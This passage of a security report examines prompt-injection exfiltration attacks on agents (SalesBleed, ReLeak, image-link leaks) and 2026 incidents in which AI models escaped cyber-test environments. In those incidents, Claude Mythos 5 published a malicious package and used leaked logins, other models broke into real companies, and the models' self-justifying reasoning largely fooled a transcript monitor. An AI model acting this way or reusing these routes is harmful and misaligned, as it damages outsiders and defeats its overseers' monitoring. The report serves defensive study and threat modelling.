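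On 24 September 2026 the company Zenity published a further attack, called SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that the attack began with the same forms and got around the control that removes untrusted links from an agent's answers. The data left through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of server names. A computer has to look up a server's name before contacting it, and the name can contain data, so data can leave even if the computer never loads a page from that server.

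The failed assumption this time was that Salesforce's control would catch every dangerous link in the agent's output. Zenity had reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished repairing the control on 18 August. Like the repair after ForcedLeak, this one blocked a route for leaking data, but instructions in a form could still manipulate the agent. Blocking routes is a sensible choice if prompt injection has no complete cure, but Salesforce must then find every route before an attacker does.

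Zenity argued that the danger extends beyond Salesforce to any agent that reads records from strangers, displays links or images, and can look up sensitive data. This combination is much like what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In its demonstration, Zenity requested company names and deal sizes, but an attacker could have requested anything the agent's search tool could find.

### ReLeak, eighteen months after EchoLeak

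Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published on 3 December, describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the new name of Aim's research department since Cato Networks bought the company. Each attack begins, as EchoLeak did, with an email that the employee need not open, and each uses a different ability of Copilot's to get the data out. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the routes and the dates on which Microsoft closed them:

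| Copilot's ability | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The code contacted an outside server, although its environment was supposed to have no network access | 17 September |
| Creating documents | Copilot saved a file containing a link, which a Microsoft service later opened in the background | 11 November |
| Displaying images | Microsoft's search service Bing fetched an image whose address contained the data | 15 November |

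The three failures differ. For running code, Microsoft had chosen the strict design that OpenAI used in 2023, which blocked all network access. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft had documented this block, but it failed. The threat model covered the right risk but was wrong that the software prevented it. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

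The document attack did not need the employee's browser to display anything, so controls on what appears in the chat window could not stop it. To foresee the attack, someone had to consider what other Microsoft software would do with a file after Copilot saved it.

The image attack exploited the same kind of mistake as EchoLeak, in which an approved Teams service fetched an outside address for the attacker. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*, the security company Varonis reported in June 2026 that Bing could do the same for data from Copilot, a flaw it described as "hiding in plain sight behind a CSP allowlist entry". Microsoft patched it that month, and Cato then reported its own route through Bing that summer. The two attacks may have used different functions of Bing, in which case Microsoft had fixed one and left the other available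 from the same approved address.

Cato sent Microsoft its three reports between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the code route within about seven weeks and the other two within about sixteen, faster than the five months it took to fix EchoLeak. Microsoft said the flaws had affected no customers, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The researchers still wrote that "too little progress has been made" since their first report.

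## 2026: security tests that were connected to the real internet

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find secret information, the "flag", on a machine belonging to a made-up organisation. Companies often switch off a product's safeguards for these tests to measure what the model can do without them. They then depend on the test environment to keep the model away from real computers, and in 2026 several companies were wrong about what that environment could reach.

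### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which staff found three incidents within a day. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from an environment made by Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers, and then entered a real organisation's systems.

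In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's first search had missed some runs that had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In all four tests the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic thought this was true, because it had misunderstood how Irregular had set up the environment. Each exercise also depended on something else that failed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September:

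| Model | What else the exercise depended on | How the model got online | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | No real company having the fictional target's name | Directly from the test machine | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public software repository being out of reach | With login details it found in the exercise | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed |
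| Internal research model | The test ending before its target shut down after 24 hours | Through the exercise's target machines | Broke into one company's systems and later stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | A command for giving up, which did not work | By the same route as the research model | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's details |

In the January run, Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, then tried seven more times later. The Mythos 5 run worried Anthropic most. The model's package was online for less than an hour, but one of the systems that installed it leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

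Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, about six months after the first incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. The transcripts contained the evidence, but Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 random runs would have had less than a one in ten chance of seeing an incident. Ordinary security monitoring would not have helped much, because it also flags the attacks that are part of the exercise.

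### How the models treated the evidence

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. Claude had kept describing the internet as part of the simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets by mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now finds "biased reasoning" in the models, meaning they interpret evidence in ways that justify what they are already doing, and "recklessness", meaning they pursue a task even when this could cause harm.

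The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool results from the model's run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, whereas the model's written reasoning during the run had clearly recognised only 1% as real. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet was simulated.

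Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real network made Mythos 5 more likely to write that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of the replays.

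Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have weaknesses. The models' answers changed with the wording of the questions, and other AI models did much of the grading. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act on a real network.

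The models' failure is separate from the testers' mistake about the environment. A more careful model would have stopped even with the connection open, and a sealed environment would have protected the outside organisations even from a reckless model.

The prompt compounded the two failures. The testers assumed that the environment had no internet access, and the prompt presented this assumption to Claude as fact, which gave Claude a reason to explain away signs of a real network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends replacing such claims with instructions, so "You do not have internet access" becomes "You should not access the internet". The instruction still applies if an engineer misconfigures the network.

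The same false assumption could also make monitoring fail. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly called the environment simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### The incidents at Meta and Google

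On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during security testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner had given the model internet access. Google made a similar disclosure on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May during an exercise run by Irregular, and that the exercise's fictional company again shared its name with a real one.

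Google did not consider this misalignment. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said the model had stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that the companies had suffered no damage. Google judged its model more favourably than Anthropic judged its own models, but Anthropic had also been fairly lenient in July, before it ran its experiments. Anthropic's research model had also stopped on recognising a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. One run in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence that it would usually do so.

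The Meta and Google cases add less evidence than independent mistakes would. Irregular writes that all the disclosures by its customers after 30 July concern the same underlying issue. One supplier built the faulty test, and several customers used it without finding the fault.

The companies also may not have agreed on the correct setting. An unnamed source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had different expectations of how these "typically internet-enabled evaluations" would run. If so, part of the problem was that they had no shared written description of the system, which is the first thing a threat model needs.

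### A wrong configuration and a wrong threat model

A configuration error is a difference between a system and its design, such as a connection an engineer left open, and correcting the setting fixes it. When the threat model is wrong, the design itself overlooks something worth protecting, a possible attacker or a route to harm, so even a correctly built system can do harm.

Many people would blame these incidents on configuration. McKerchar had described OpenAI's incident as mainly about containment, where security fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. Anthropic's account partly supports this view, since the company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Irregular also thinks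 better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

However, two other tests went wrong that summer without a connection being left open by mistake, so correcting Irregular's settings would not have prevented them. OpenAI's models escaped an environment that was meant to be sealed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it access.

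Anthropic's precautions and its own account also suggest a gap in its threat model, rather than just a mistyped setting. It ran the tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protected Anthropic from the model but did not protect others on the internet. In April the company had begun a large effort to strengthen security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic writes that "What this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside partners.

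Anthropic had made a similar admission in July, writing that a test containing only fictional scenarios may look low-risk, but "we need to change how we model such threats" as AI becomes more capable. Irregular lists "Threat model" among its own lessons, noting that most security tools protect an organisation from attackers, while few protect outsiders from a skilled, automated attacker inside it. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company will revise its threat models to account for rogue AI behaviour.

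The old assumption was probably reasonable when Anthropic started these tests in February 2025, with 40 short challenges and a much weaker model. By 2026 a single run could last 10 to 34 hours, and the models could register accounts and break into poorly protected websites on their own. Neither company has published the threat model it was using, so one can only infer it from the defences. Those defences are consistent with a threat model that treated the AI as the thing being measured and not as a possible attacker.

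An open connection was therefore the immediate cause of Anthropic's incidents, and the threat model helps explain why the fault lasted so long. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. None of the four prompts specified which systems were in scope. If the threat model had included harm to outsiders, someone would have had a reason to check the connection before each run and watch the runs live.

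Some assumptions can also become false without anyone changing the test. Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, but in this case it missed a little-known domain. Even a successful check may become outdated because people register new domains all the time, so Irregular now wants to repeat it before each run. Salesforce had the opposite problem when a domain on its allowlist expired.

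Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions. By default the environment must have no internet access, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must also state the scope in the prompt and monitor runs live. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the exercise. For its own tests, Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

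Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, though a rule that every test must be sealed would be simpler. A model that could do little offline might be dangerous once it was released and connected. Anthropic allows for exceptions to sealed testing if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope, but its own finding about the monitor suggests this will be hard.

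A setup error gave OpenAI's newest models extra access at the start of an AISI test published on 1 December, as the institute disclosed in its blog post about the test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that its designers had threat-modelled and reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

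The institute by mistake gave the models more access than it had planned when it measured their contextual capabilities, so the 12 successes do not establish how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed from the intended starting point. The institute still thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model's hacking ability. The abstract of its paper mentions the disabled safeguards but not the extra access, so anyone who reads only the abstract will assume the test ran as planned.

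## Why the delay recurs: explanations tested on the cases

Most of the dates below come from the timelines at the end of Johann Rehberger's posts on Embrace The Red. A company "accepted" a problem when it first treated the problem as a real security flaw. The last column lists later products from the same company with a similar fault.

| Case | Launch | First report | Accepted | Repaired | Later products |
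|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat loads images | Feb 2023 | 8 Apr 2023 | By 15 Jun 2023 | By 15 Jun 2023 | Azure AI Playground (2023), GitHub Copilot Chat (2024), Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025, 2026) |
| ChatGPT loads images | By Mar 2023 | 9 Apr 2023 | By Dec 2023 | Dec 2023, website only | Mac and Android apps (2024) |
| Claude loads images | Unknown | 12 Jul 2023 | 18 Jul 2023 | 26 Jul 2023 | None known |
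| Google's Generative AI Studio loads images | Unknown | 30 Aug 2023 | Same day | By 19 Oct 2023 | NotebookLM (public by Jun 2024) |
| ChatGPT's memory stores a stranger's text | Feb 2024 | May 2024 | Unclear | Sep 2024, the leak only | Memory planted through SearchGPT (Dec 2024) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot leaks data after an email (EchoLeak) | Unknown | Jan 2025 | By Apr 2025 | By 11 Jun 2025 | Three more routes in the same product (2026) |
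| Claude's code environment allows uploads to any account | Sep 2025 | 25 Oct 2025 | 30 Oct 2025 | Between mid-Jan and May 2026 | Claude Cowork (Jan 2026) |
| Anthropic's security tests reach the internet | First incident Jan 2026 | None from outside | Jul 2026 | Tests stopped 23 Jul 2026 | None known |

The three delays are measured from launch. Launch dates are the least certain column because companies rarely announce that a chatbot can now display pictures. Microsoft closed Bing Chat's image leak about four months after announcing the product. OpenAI released its first partial fix about eight months after Rehberger's report, and about nine months after the earliest version on which anyone had demonstrated the leak. It repaired the Mac app nine months after that fix. Anthropic accepted within two months that Claude's code environment could leak data, but repaired the route four to nine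 months after launch. The delay to the next product is the longest. Microsoft was still closing an image leak in November 2026, 45 months after it announced Bing Chat.

Rehberger reported the image flaw to four companies in 2023, so their responses are fairly comparable. Anthropic closed it in 14 days, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Google accepted the report after 22 minutes and confirmed a fix within 50 days, and Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* suggests that the fix was in place some weeks earlier. Microsoft took at most 68 days. The flaw was therefore neither hard to understand nor very hard to fix, and any explanation for OpenAI's eight months has to account for why the other three companies were much faster. Anthropic's quick fix also didn't lead to a similar response later. It confirmed the image leak within six days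 in 2023, but in 2025 it dismissed the report about its code environment in an hour.

### Expertise in the earlier product

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. After several puzzles that needed the same long method, most people kept using it on puzzles with a much shorter solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. A specialist who has learned to judge a chatbot by what it writes might similarly keep doing so after the product starts loading images. Researchers in industrial safety describe a related gap between "work as imagined" in a company's procedures and "work as done" by its staff. A security reviewer may study the product described in the design documents while customers use a version with plugins and connected accounts.

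If this were the main cause, experienced people would make many of the mistakes, especially where the new product looked like the old one. Anthropic's account of its chat product, claude.ai, gives some support. The company writes that claude.ai has "a more traditional threat model", and that work before the launch was mostly traditional security work, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services. The aim was to protect Anthropic's own infrastructure and to protect customers from one another. Yet Rehberger had Claude upload one customer's conversation to another customer's account in this same product. The engineers had the right aim, but the attacker didn't have to break into anything because the victim's own assistant uploaded the file.

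For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built agents for users. Nine said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or clear responsibilities. They had to learn on their own, extrapolating from earlier non-agent AI products. One complained that hardly any senior colleagues had built an agent.

These developers had noticed new dangers, however. Ten were worried about attacks on the tools and other resources agents use, and 14 about agents leaking private or proprietary information. Other developers may be less aware, because these all worked for one company and Lee and colleagues had recruited people with experience of addressing such risks. OpenAI's testers also found prompt injection before plugins launched in March 2023. Old habits may explain why a reviewer misses a particular route, but they are a poor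 explanation for delay at a company that has received a working demonstration. Nobody in these cases tested the reviewers for the Einstellung effect, so it remains an analogy.

### Which team handles the report

Most of the attacks in the table combine a model that follows an outsider's instructions with ordinary software that lets data out. A company with separate teams for model behaviour and security has to decide which one gets the report. If this split explains the delay, reports of such attacks should go to the wrong team, and the company should reverse its decision once the right team has read them. The report on Claude's code environment fits this well, since Anthropic closed it as a model safety issue and reversed the decision within five days. OpenAI also closed the ChatGPT memory report as a model safety issue.

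Google provides a counterexample. It rated the image leak as an "abuse-related methodology with high impact, but low likelihood", which also sounds as if the report isn't about a proper vulnerability. But it paid Rehberger a reward and fixed the product. A category like "model safety" may do little harm if the report still reaches someone who can change the software.

Security and machine learning specialists do seem to know different things. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposal for threat modelling of language model applications, warns that ordinary software-security practice is likely to overlook threats specific to machine learning. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of staff who monitor companies for break-ins, gave participants definitions of five risks specific to language models in case they did not have them in mind. One was model drift, in which a model's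 performance gets worse over time. In the table's cases, however, the missing knowledge was mostly about ordinary software, such as what a browser requests or whose key accompanies an upload. Machine learning specialists could easily have missed these details too.

Lee and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond security teams. Fifteen of the 35 developers they studied described having limited responsibility for risks in components other teams had built, or for risks they considered outside their job. One had to work around a vulnerability in a tool they depended on because it was "not a priority" for the team responsible.

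The division between teams can explain only what happens after a report arrives, not why the product launched with the flaw. It is also hard to apply to the first case, because OpenAI had no bug bounty programme when Rehberger wrote to the company in April 2023. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls communicating with OpenAI by email and finding "little traction or appetite to fix the problem".

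### Features reviewed one at a time

Another explanation is that companies check each feature separately, although the harm comes from using several together. If so, reviewers would rate a flaw as minor until someone demonstrates the whole attack. In January 2024, for example, Rehberger reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use invisible characters to hide data in a link. Microsoft rated it as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*. Microsoft reconsidered after he combined the flaw with prompt injection and Copilot's ability to search for further emails, and showed that an attacker could steal login codes. Similarly, OpenAI closed the report on ChatGPT's memory but fixed the leak after Rehberger combined memory with images.

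ChatGPT's plugins show how quickly the combinations multiply. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counted 445 approved plugins in 2023, of which 51 used OAuth, a standard way to let one service act in a user's account on another. A reviewer could have examined each plugin individually, but together they form 98,790 pairs, about 21,000 of which include at least one of the 51. OpenAI required plugins to ask the user before taking an action, which would have made most pairs less dangerous. Rehberger sampled the plugins, found several that another plugin could trigger without asking the user, and concluded that OpenAI was not enforcing the rule.

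A general rule removes the need to check every pair, and one was public by June 2024. Willison (2024) wrote that any chat interface has this vulnerability if it handles both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images. He listed five earlier products with the flaw, from ChatGPT to Amazon Q. A product team could have applied his rule in an afternoon. Separate reviews therefore explain the first image leaks well, but those after mid-2024 less well.

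### Repairs that stay in one product

Each team repaired only its own product, in a way that would not have protected the next one, and this explains more of the repeats. Microsoft repaired Bing Chat with a list of approved image servers. Five weeks later, Rehberger reported the same leak in Azure AI Playground, where developers try out models. As far as he could tell, Microsoft fixed it by inserting a space into the Markdown so that the page no longer recognised an image (Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, appears to have stopped displaying all Markdown images in Copilot Chat.

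The GitHub case also shows that a company can know about a flaw and still leave it unfixed. When GitHub confirmed Rehberger's report in March 2024, it told him it was already tracking the bug internally. It confirmed the fix on 12 June, after he asked about it, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

OpenAI may face the same difficulty with the link check it described in early 2026. Rehberger welcomed the check but warned that some developers at OpenAI might not know about it or use it. He had often seen this problem in his own security work.

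A repair can also bring the same mistake into another company's product. The email assistant Superhuman loaded images only from approved addresses, one of which was docs.google.com. As Willison explained in January 2026, Google Forms runs at that address and stores data sent in a web request, so an attacker could collect the contents of a user's emails in a form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

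### Papers and official lists

Products may change faster than the documents specialists rely on, and the official lists did come later than the features. OWASP published its first list of risks for language-model applications in August 2023, six months after Microsoft announced Bing Chat. The list covered indirect prompt injection and insecure plugins, and one example mentioned data leaving through Markdown. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, added prompt injection that October. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included indirect prompt injection in the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy.

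Threat models took longer to cover memory. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024, and OWASP included memory poisoning in a guide to threats against agents a year later. NIST added a section on agents in March 2025, and MITRE ATLAS added memory poisoning around October 2025, about 20 months after OpenAI's tests began.

Late lists do not seem to explain the late repairs. Microsoft and Anthropic repaired their image leaks before OWASP published its first list, while OpenAI took another four months after it. A direct report from a researcher seems to have mattered more to all three companies. Lists may matter more to smaller companies whose products no researcher has tested. IBM's developers also recognized some risks before their list fully covered them. Lee and colleagues compared the developers' concerns with the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that combines several earlier frameworks, and found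 that it did not fully cover three of the ten agent risks they raised, including an agent breaking the rules its developers had set.

Academic papers have been slow in a different way, because many study the model and leave out the product. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 earlier reviews of language-model security and found that only a handful covered the system around the model. It also noted that researchers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, although the two have different threat models.

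More papers would not necessarily close the gap, which seems to be less a delay than a result of researchers and companies working on different problems. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 59 papers with 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins. They found that researchers paid little attention to the defences companies use, and that companies had not adopted the ones researchers prefer.

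### Settings that people cannot see

Outsiders can't model a connection they don't know about. If hidden settings caused the delays, we would expect companies to understand their own products well and outside experts to make most of the errors. OpenAI's link check is the best example of a hidden detail that hindered outsiders. Rehberger guessed in December 2023 that the check might use Microsoft's Bing index, and learned from an OpenAI paper more than two years later that it used OpenAI's own index.

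The other cases mostly contradict this explanation. Anthropic had published its list of approved addresses, which helped an outsider, Rehberger, find a fault the company had missed. He became suspicious at the first entry. Microsoft's list for Bing Chat was also visible to anyone who inspected the page. In its security tests, Anthropic itself didn't know about the open connection, and the UK AI Security Institute's testers had allowed internet access on purpose.

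Users are in a worse position than researchers. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants understood an agent mainly through what they could inspect, such as its output, file changes and logs. They were less sure how it used data and what it did in the background. This may be one reason the bare-model picture persists even among people who use agents every day, since they see the text on the screen but not an image request or an upload.

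### Getting used to the risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle came back safely each time, and NASA gradually began treating the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In an essay that Willison (2025) discussed, Rehberger argued that AI companies are going through the same process, treating a model's outputs "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe" even though an attacker may have influenced them.

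This process takes time, so it cannot explain OpenAI's April 2023 decision, which came within weeks of the first demonstrations. It fits the later cases better. OpenAI cut its first code interpreter off from the internet, and two and a half years later Anthropic gave Claude's code interpreter limited internet access by default. Anthropic also writes that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine, though a year earlier it would have rejected the idea "out of hand".

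Anthropic says it changed its mind because its safeguards had improved and because not using agents now meant giving up too much. Those may be good reasons, and a company that revises a rule for good reasons has not drifted. But NASA's engineers also wrote down their reasons, so stated reasons alone don't rule out drift. Better evidence is whether the company still refuses some things. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it thought the model could do too much damage, which counts against simple drift.

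The evidence for habituation among users is stronger. Besides the high approval rate for Claude Code's requests, Anthropic found that experienced users let it act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted it more often, so some of them had probably changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

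Programmers may also think less about security when an assistant writes the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then gave 14 of them a programming task with Google's Gemini CLI. Most did not address security during the task, even though they had just discussed it. The sample is small, and the study had no comparison group working without the assistant, so it cannot show how much the assistant contributed to this lapse.

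### Whether companies accepted the risk

The explanations so far treat the delays as mistakes, but some may have been deliberate. A company can launch a feature knowing that some attacks will work, because it expects users to gain more than they lose, and then block the worst ones as researchers find them. A company that waited for complete security would never release an agent, because nobody knows how to secure one completely, as the internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla writes in a working draft on AI security policy (ekr, 2026).

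The record of harm partly supports this view. Most of the attacks in the table are researchers' demonstrations, and Microsoft said that neither EchoLeak nor the later flaws had affected any customers. Rehberger agreed with Google that the image leak was unlikely to be exploited. Anthropic had warned users about data theft before he reported the upload route.

Whether such a bet is sensible depends on both the probability of a successful attack and the damage it could do. Anthropic reports that the probability has fallen, while the potential damage grows with every new kind of access. If better training cuts an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, but new access makes each success 50 times as harmful, the expected harm is five times as high.

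IBM's developers described this kind of trade-off. Twelve of the 35 told Lee and colleagues that safeguards can make an agent perform worse. Ten said safety work competed with business priorities, and 22 said it raised engineering costs. One developer said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is."

A company can only accept a risk it knows about, though. Anthropic lists the upload route among the risks it "missed", and it did not know that its tests were online. In both cases it had accepted a general danger without knowing the particular route. OpenAI's "won't fix" is more likely to have been a deliberate decision to accept a risk, because Rehberger had shown the company exactly how the leak worked. But OpenAI has not published its reasons, and the conversations at risk were its users'.

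The IBM interviews suggest a third possibility, that easy fixes wait because harder problems take priority. Developers ranked risks that nobody knew how to mitigate above those with a straightforward remedy. That is understandable, since the hard problems need the most work, but an easy repair can then wait for months even when everyone agrees it should happen. GitHub left a bug it was already tracking open for three months, which looks more like this than like ignorance or a considered bet.

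### What the published cases leave out

The table contains only failures that someone found and published. When a company reviews a feature properly and launches it safely, there is usually nothing to report. OpenAI's offline code interpreter is one of the few successes on record, and we know about it only because OpenAI described it in an announcement. The cases therefore can't show what share of new features launch with an outdated threat model, and that share may be small.

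One researcher, Rehberger, found most of the flaws from 2023 and 2024, so "None known" in Claude's row may mean that Anthropic applied the lesson to its later products or that Rehberger was busy with other companies. The table can also understate the delays, because it omits flaws that nobody has found or that a company repaired quietly, and the undiscovered ones have the longest delays.

When Anthropic searched its own records, it also counted the uneventful runs, which is rarely done. In the wider scan of August 2026, Claude read all 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found nothing as serious as the four known incidents. Such incidents were clearly rare, but the search does not give a failure rate for security tests, because many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

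A route also looks obvious once someone has demonstrated it, so it is fairer to judge each launch by what was public that day. By that standard, OpenAI deserves little blame for letting ChatGPT display images by March 2023, because Samoilenko and Rehberger had not yet published their attacks. It deserves more for the Mac app in 2024, because Rehberger had warned the previous December that each new app would need the check. When Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, the upload route had been public on Rehberger's blog since the previous October.

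## Methods for modelling the whole deployed system

To check a launch against what is already public, a product team needs to list the sources of text its product takes in, the private data it can reach, and the ways data can leave. Multiplying the lengths of the three lists gives the number of paths to examine.

Suppose an email assistant reads three kinds of text that a stranger can write: messages, attachments and linked web pages. It can search four private stores: the mailbox, the address book, the calendar and a folder of files. It can send data out only by email. To steal data, an attacker needs one input, one store and one outgoing channel, so there are 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 paths.

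| Product | Untrusted inputs | Private stores | Outward channels | Paths to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| With image loading | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| With image loading and memory | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

Image loading adds a channel. Memory adds both an input and a store, because it puts text from earlier conversations into the model's context and holds facts about the user. Memory adds 16 paths, and 14 of them combine it with an input or a store that the assistant already had, so a team that reviewed memory by itself would miss most of the new paths.

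These figures count paths to examine and are not probabilities, so an assistant with 40 well-guarded paths may be safer than one with a single open path. The count is more useful for comparing repairs. If engineers restrict images to addresses that no attacker can read, they remove a channel and halve the paths from 40 to 20. Most of the work is in building the inventory, and multiplication can't reveal a channel missing from it, such as the approved Microsoft services that fetched outside addresses for attackers.

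### Data-flow diagrams and trust zones

A data-flow diagram shows a system's components as boxes and the data moving between them as arrows. The security firm Trail of Bits (2025) uses these diagrams in a procedure called TRAIL, short for Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle. Analysts first list the components with the client. They draw a trust boundary wherever a security control guards, or should guard, a connection between two components, and group components that share boundaries into trust zones. Then they go through the connections, especially those that cross a boundary, and write short attack scenarios describing who could misuse each one. In a full review, they also assess the scenarios' severity and recommend fixes. Because they examine every connection, they can find weaknesses that don't belong to any single component.

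Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from 2026, presents a threat model for browsers with built-in AI agents. It has four kinds of zone. The chat is one, including the conversation history and the software that runs the agent. Other companies' servers are another, usually including the one that runs the model. Each website the user visits is a separate zone, and the rest of the internet is the last. Every tool the agent has moves data between zones, in one of four ways:

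| Flow class | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | A stranger's text into the chat | Fetching a web page or attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website into the chat | Reading a mailbox where the user is logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat into a website | Logging the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat to the outside | Opening a web address |

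With INJECTION alone, an attacker can put false information in the chat. In one test, a document made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. If the agent also has a CTX_OUT tool, the attacker can read the chat. If it has CTX_IN as well, the attacker can steal data from sites where the user is logged in. With INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN, a page can log the user in to the attacker's account, where the user may enter private information, thinking the account is their own.

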